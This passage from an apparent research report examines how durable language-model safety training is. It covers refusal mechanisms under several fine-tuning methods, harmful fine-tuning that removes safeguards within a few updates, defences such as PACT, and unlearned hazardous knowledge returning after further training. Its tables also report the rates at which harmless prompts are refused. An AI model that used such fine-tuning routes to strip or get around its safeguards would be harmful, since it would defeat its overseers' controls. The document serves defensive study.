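Suppression can also be fragile if it depends on a few parts of the network. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with each of three methods. These were ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with written reasoning added before each safety decision, and ORPO, which trains on preferred and rejected replies without a reference model. ORPO includes an ordinary loss on the preferred reply, a known guard against likelihood displacement. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of hostile prompts that drew a harmful reply, and the second is the share of harmless prompts refused.

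| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Supervised | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

To see how each model refuses, the researchers compared its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, then swapped activity between the two to find which components mattered. In all three models, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced patterns more similar to each other than to those from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, training with reasoning made the difference in activity between harmful and harmless prompts grow gradually across the layers instead of peaking in the middle ones.

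No method gave all three properties the researchers wanted: refusal spread over many components, no loss of general ability when they strengthened refusal, and behaviour they could correct with a small edit. In Llama, for instance, pushing internal activity hard towards refusal cut accuracy on a knowledge test from around 30 percent to between 0 and 4 percent.

The study tested neither online reinforcement learning nor an unlikelihood loss, so its results are at most suggestive for the methods in this report. ORPO also used a different set of examples from the other two methods, so the training objective may not explain all of its advantage. In Gemma, the ranking of important components under ORPO was unstable when the researchers resampled the prompts.

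### Suppression after further fine-tuning

Restoring an output takes far fewer training steps than suppressing it. In the earlier calculation, unlikelihood training took almost 10,000 steps to cut the threat's probability from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. Ordinary training on the threat makes its largest updates when the threat is rare, and at the same step size it returns the probability to 5 percent in about 40 steps.

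Real models lose their suppression quickly for a similar reason. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful examples, the harm rate rose from 1.5 percent to 87.9 percent in six updates. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the chat model gave the harmful answers little probability. Harmless data sometimes raised the harm rate too. Training on dialogue summaries raised it to 23.4 percent for Llama, but only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent for Gemma.

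The researchers then limited how far fine-tuning could move the opening. They multiplied the usual gradient for each token by

2 / ( 1 + (π(token)/π₀(token))^β ),

where π₀ is the safety-trained model. This is NPO's multiplier reversed, so it stops training from raising a token too far instead of lowering it too far. For a token that has become ten times as likely, it is 0.02 at β = 2 and 0.89 at β = 0.1. They set β at 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. With the harmful examples, Llama's final harm rate was 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent without the constraint. With the summaries it was 3.2 percent, and the quality score fell only from 51.7 to 50.1.

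Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, constrain particular tokens instead of positions. They identified the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, such as "I" and "cannot". Making these tokens more likely in a base model cut its harm rate from 33.5 to 0.5 percent. During fine-tuning, their method, PACT, adds a forward KL term that covers only these tokens and gives the most important ones more weight. Harmful training text can distort the safety-trained model's predictions, so PACT mixes in predictions that the same model makes without the user's prompt.

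They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy, mathematics | Harm rate afterwards | Accuracy, news topics | Harm rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 7.0% | 83.2% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 94.5% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Constraint on opening tokens | 56.0% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 45.5% |
| PACT | 80.9% | 29.5% | 89.1% | 13.5% |

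PACT kept nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning and much more of the safety, but fine-tuning on the mathematics data still made the model four times as harmful. The constraint on opening tokens did far worse here than in the original tests, so results from one model and dataset may not carry over to others.

On the news task, the largest drop in harm came from adding the predictions made without the prompt, although Wang and colleagues credit a few tokens in their title. A KL term over the whole vocabulary left a harm rate of 73.0 percent. Restricting it to the 50 tokens lowered the rate to 69.0 percent, weighting them lowered it to 51.5 percent, and adding the predictions lowered it to 10.5 percent. Wang and colleagues did not try those predictions with a KL term over all tokens, which might work as well. When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning raised the harm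 rate only from 7.0 to 8.0 percent, so there was little for PACT to prevent.

### What the weights retain

When a harmful output depends on specialised knowledge, it matters whether training removes that knowledge or only makes the model less likely to state it. Research on unlearning mostly finds that the knowledge remains. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) trained models to forget facts using gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and two other methods, then fine-tuned them on 10% or 30% of those facts. The models recovered much of the rest. In most cases, even fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary instructions restored some of the knowledge.

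*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise finds that harmless data can revive forgotten content. It also offers a useful baseline, a model retrained without that content, which should not recover it from such data. Newer methods have not solved the problem. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method and a recent competitor both performed worse after one pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten data.

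*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers an explanation. Gradient ascent and NPO change the probabilities of outputs but may leave intact the structure that the original training created. Fine-tuning on a related topic can then strengthen that structure, even if the new training data contains none of the deleted text. The theory covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning, not pretraining.

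In one experiment, however, further training made almost no additional suppressed text recoverable. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) tested two versions of GPT-2 Medium that had been trained with NPO to suppress certain text, using a round of further training that had revived such text in other models. The share of the text that could be recovered rose from 71.0 to 71.3 percent in one version and stayed at 32.0 percent in the other. NPO had therefore left much of the text recoverable before any further training, and the paper warns against generalising from one small model.

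These studies did not test the unlikelihood loss. It probably leaves at least as much knowledge in the model as gradient ascent does, since it moves the logits in the same direction but by less and less as an output becomes rare.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three other unlearning methods on hazardous biology knowledge from pretraining. Nearly all of the model's original test performance returned within 200 fine-tuning steps, and no method was robust. By contrast, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data still lacked such knowledge after as many as 10,000 steps. The Gauss-Newton paper suggests applying the same unlearning update again after each round of fine-tuning, which takes little compute. That works for a company that fine-tunes its own model or sells fine-tuning as a service, but not once other people have the weights.
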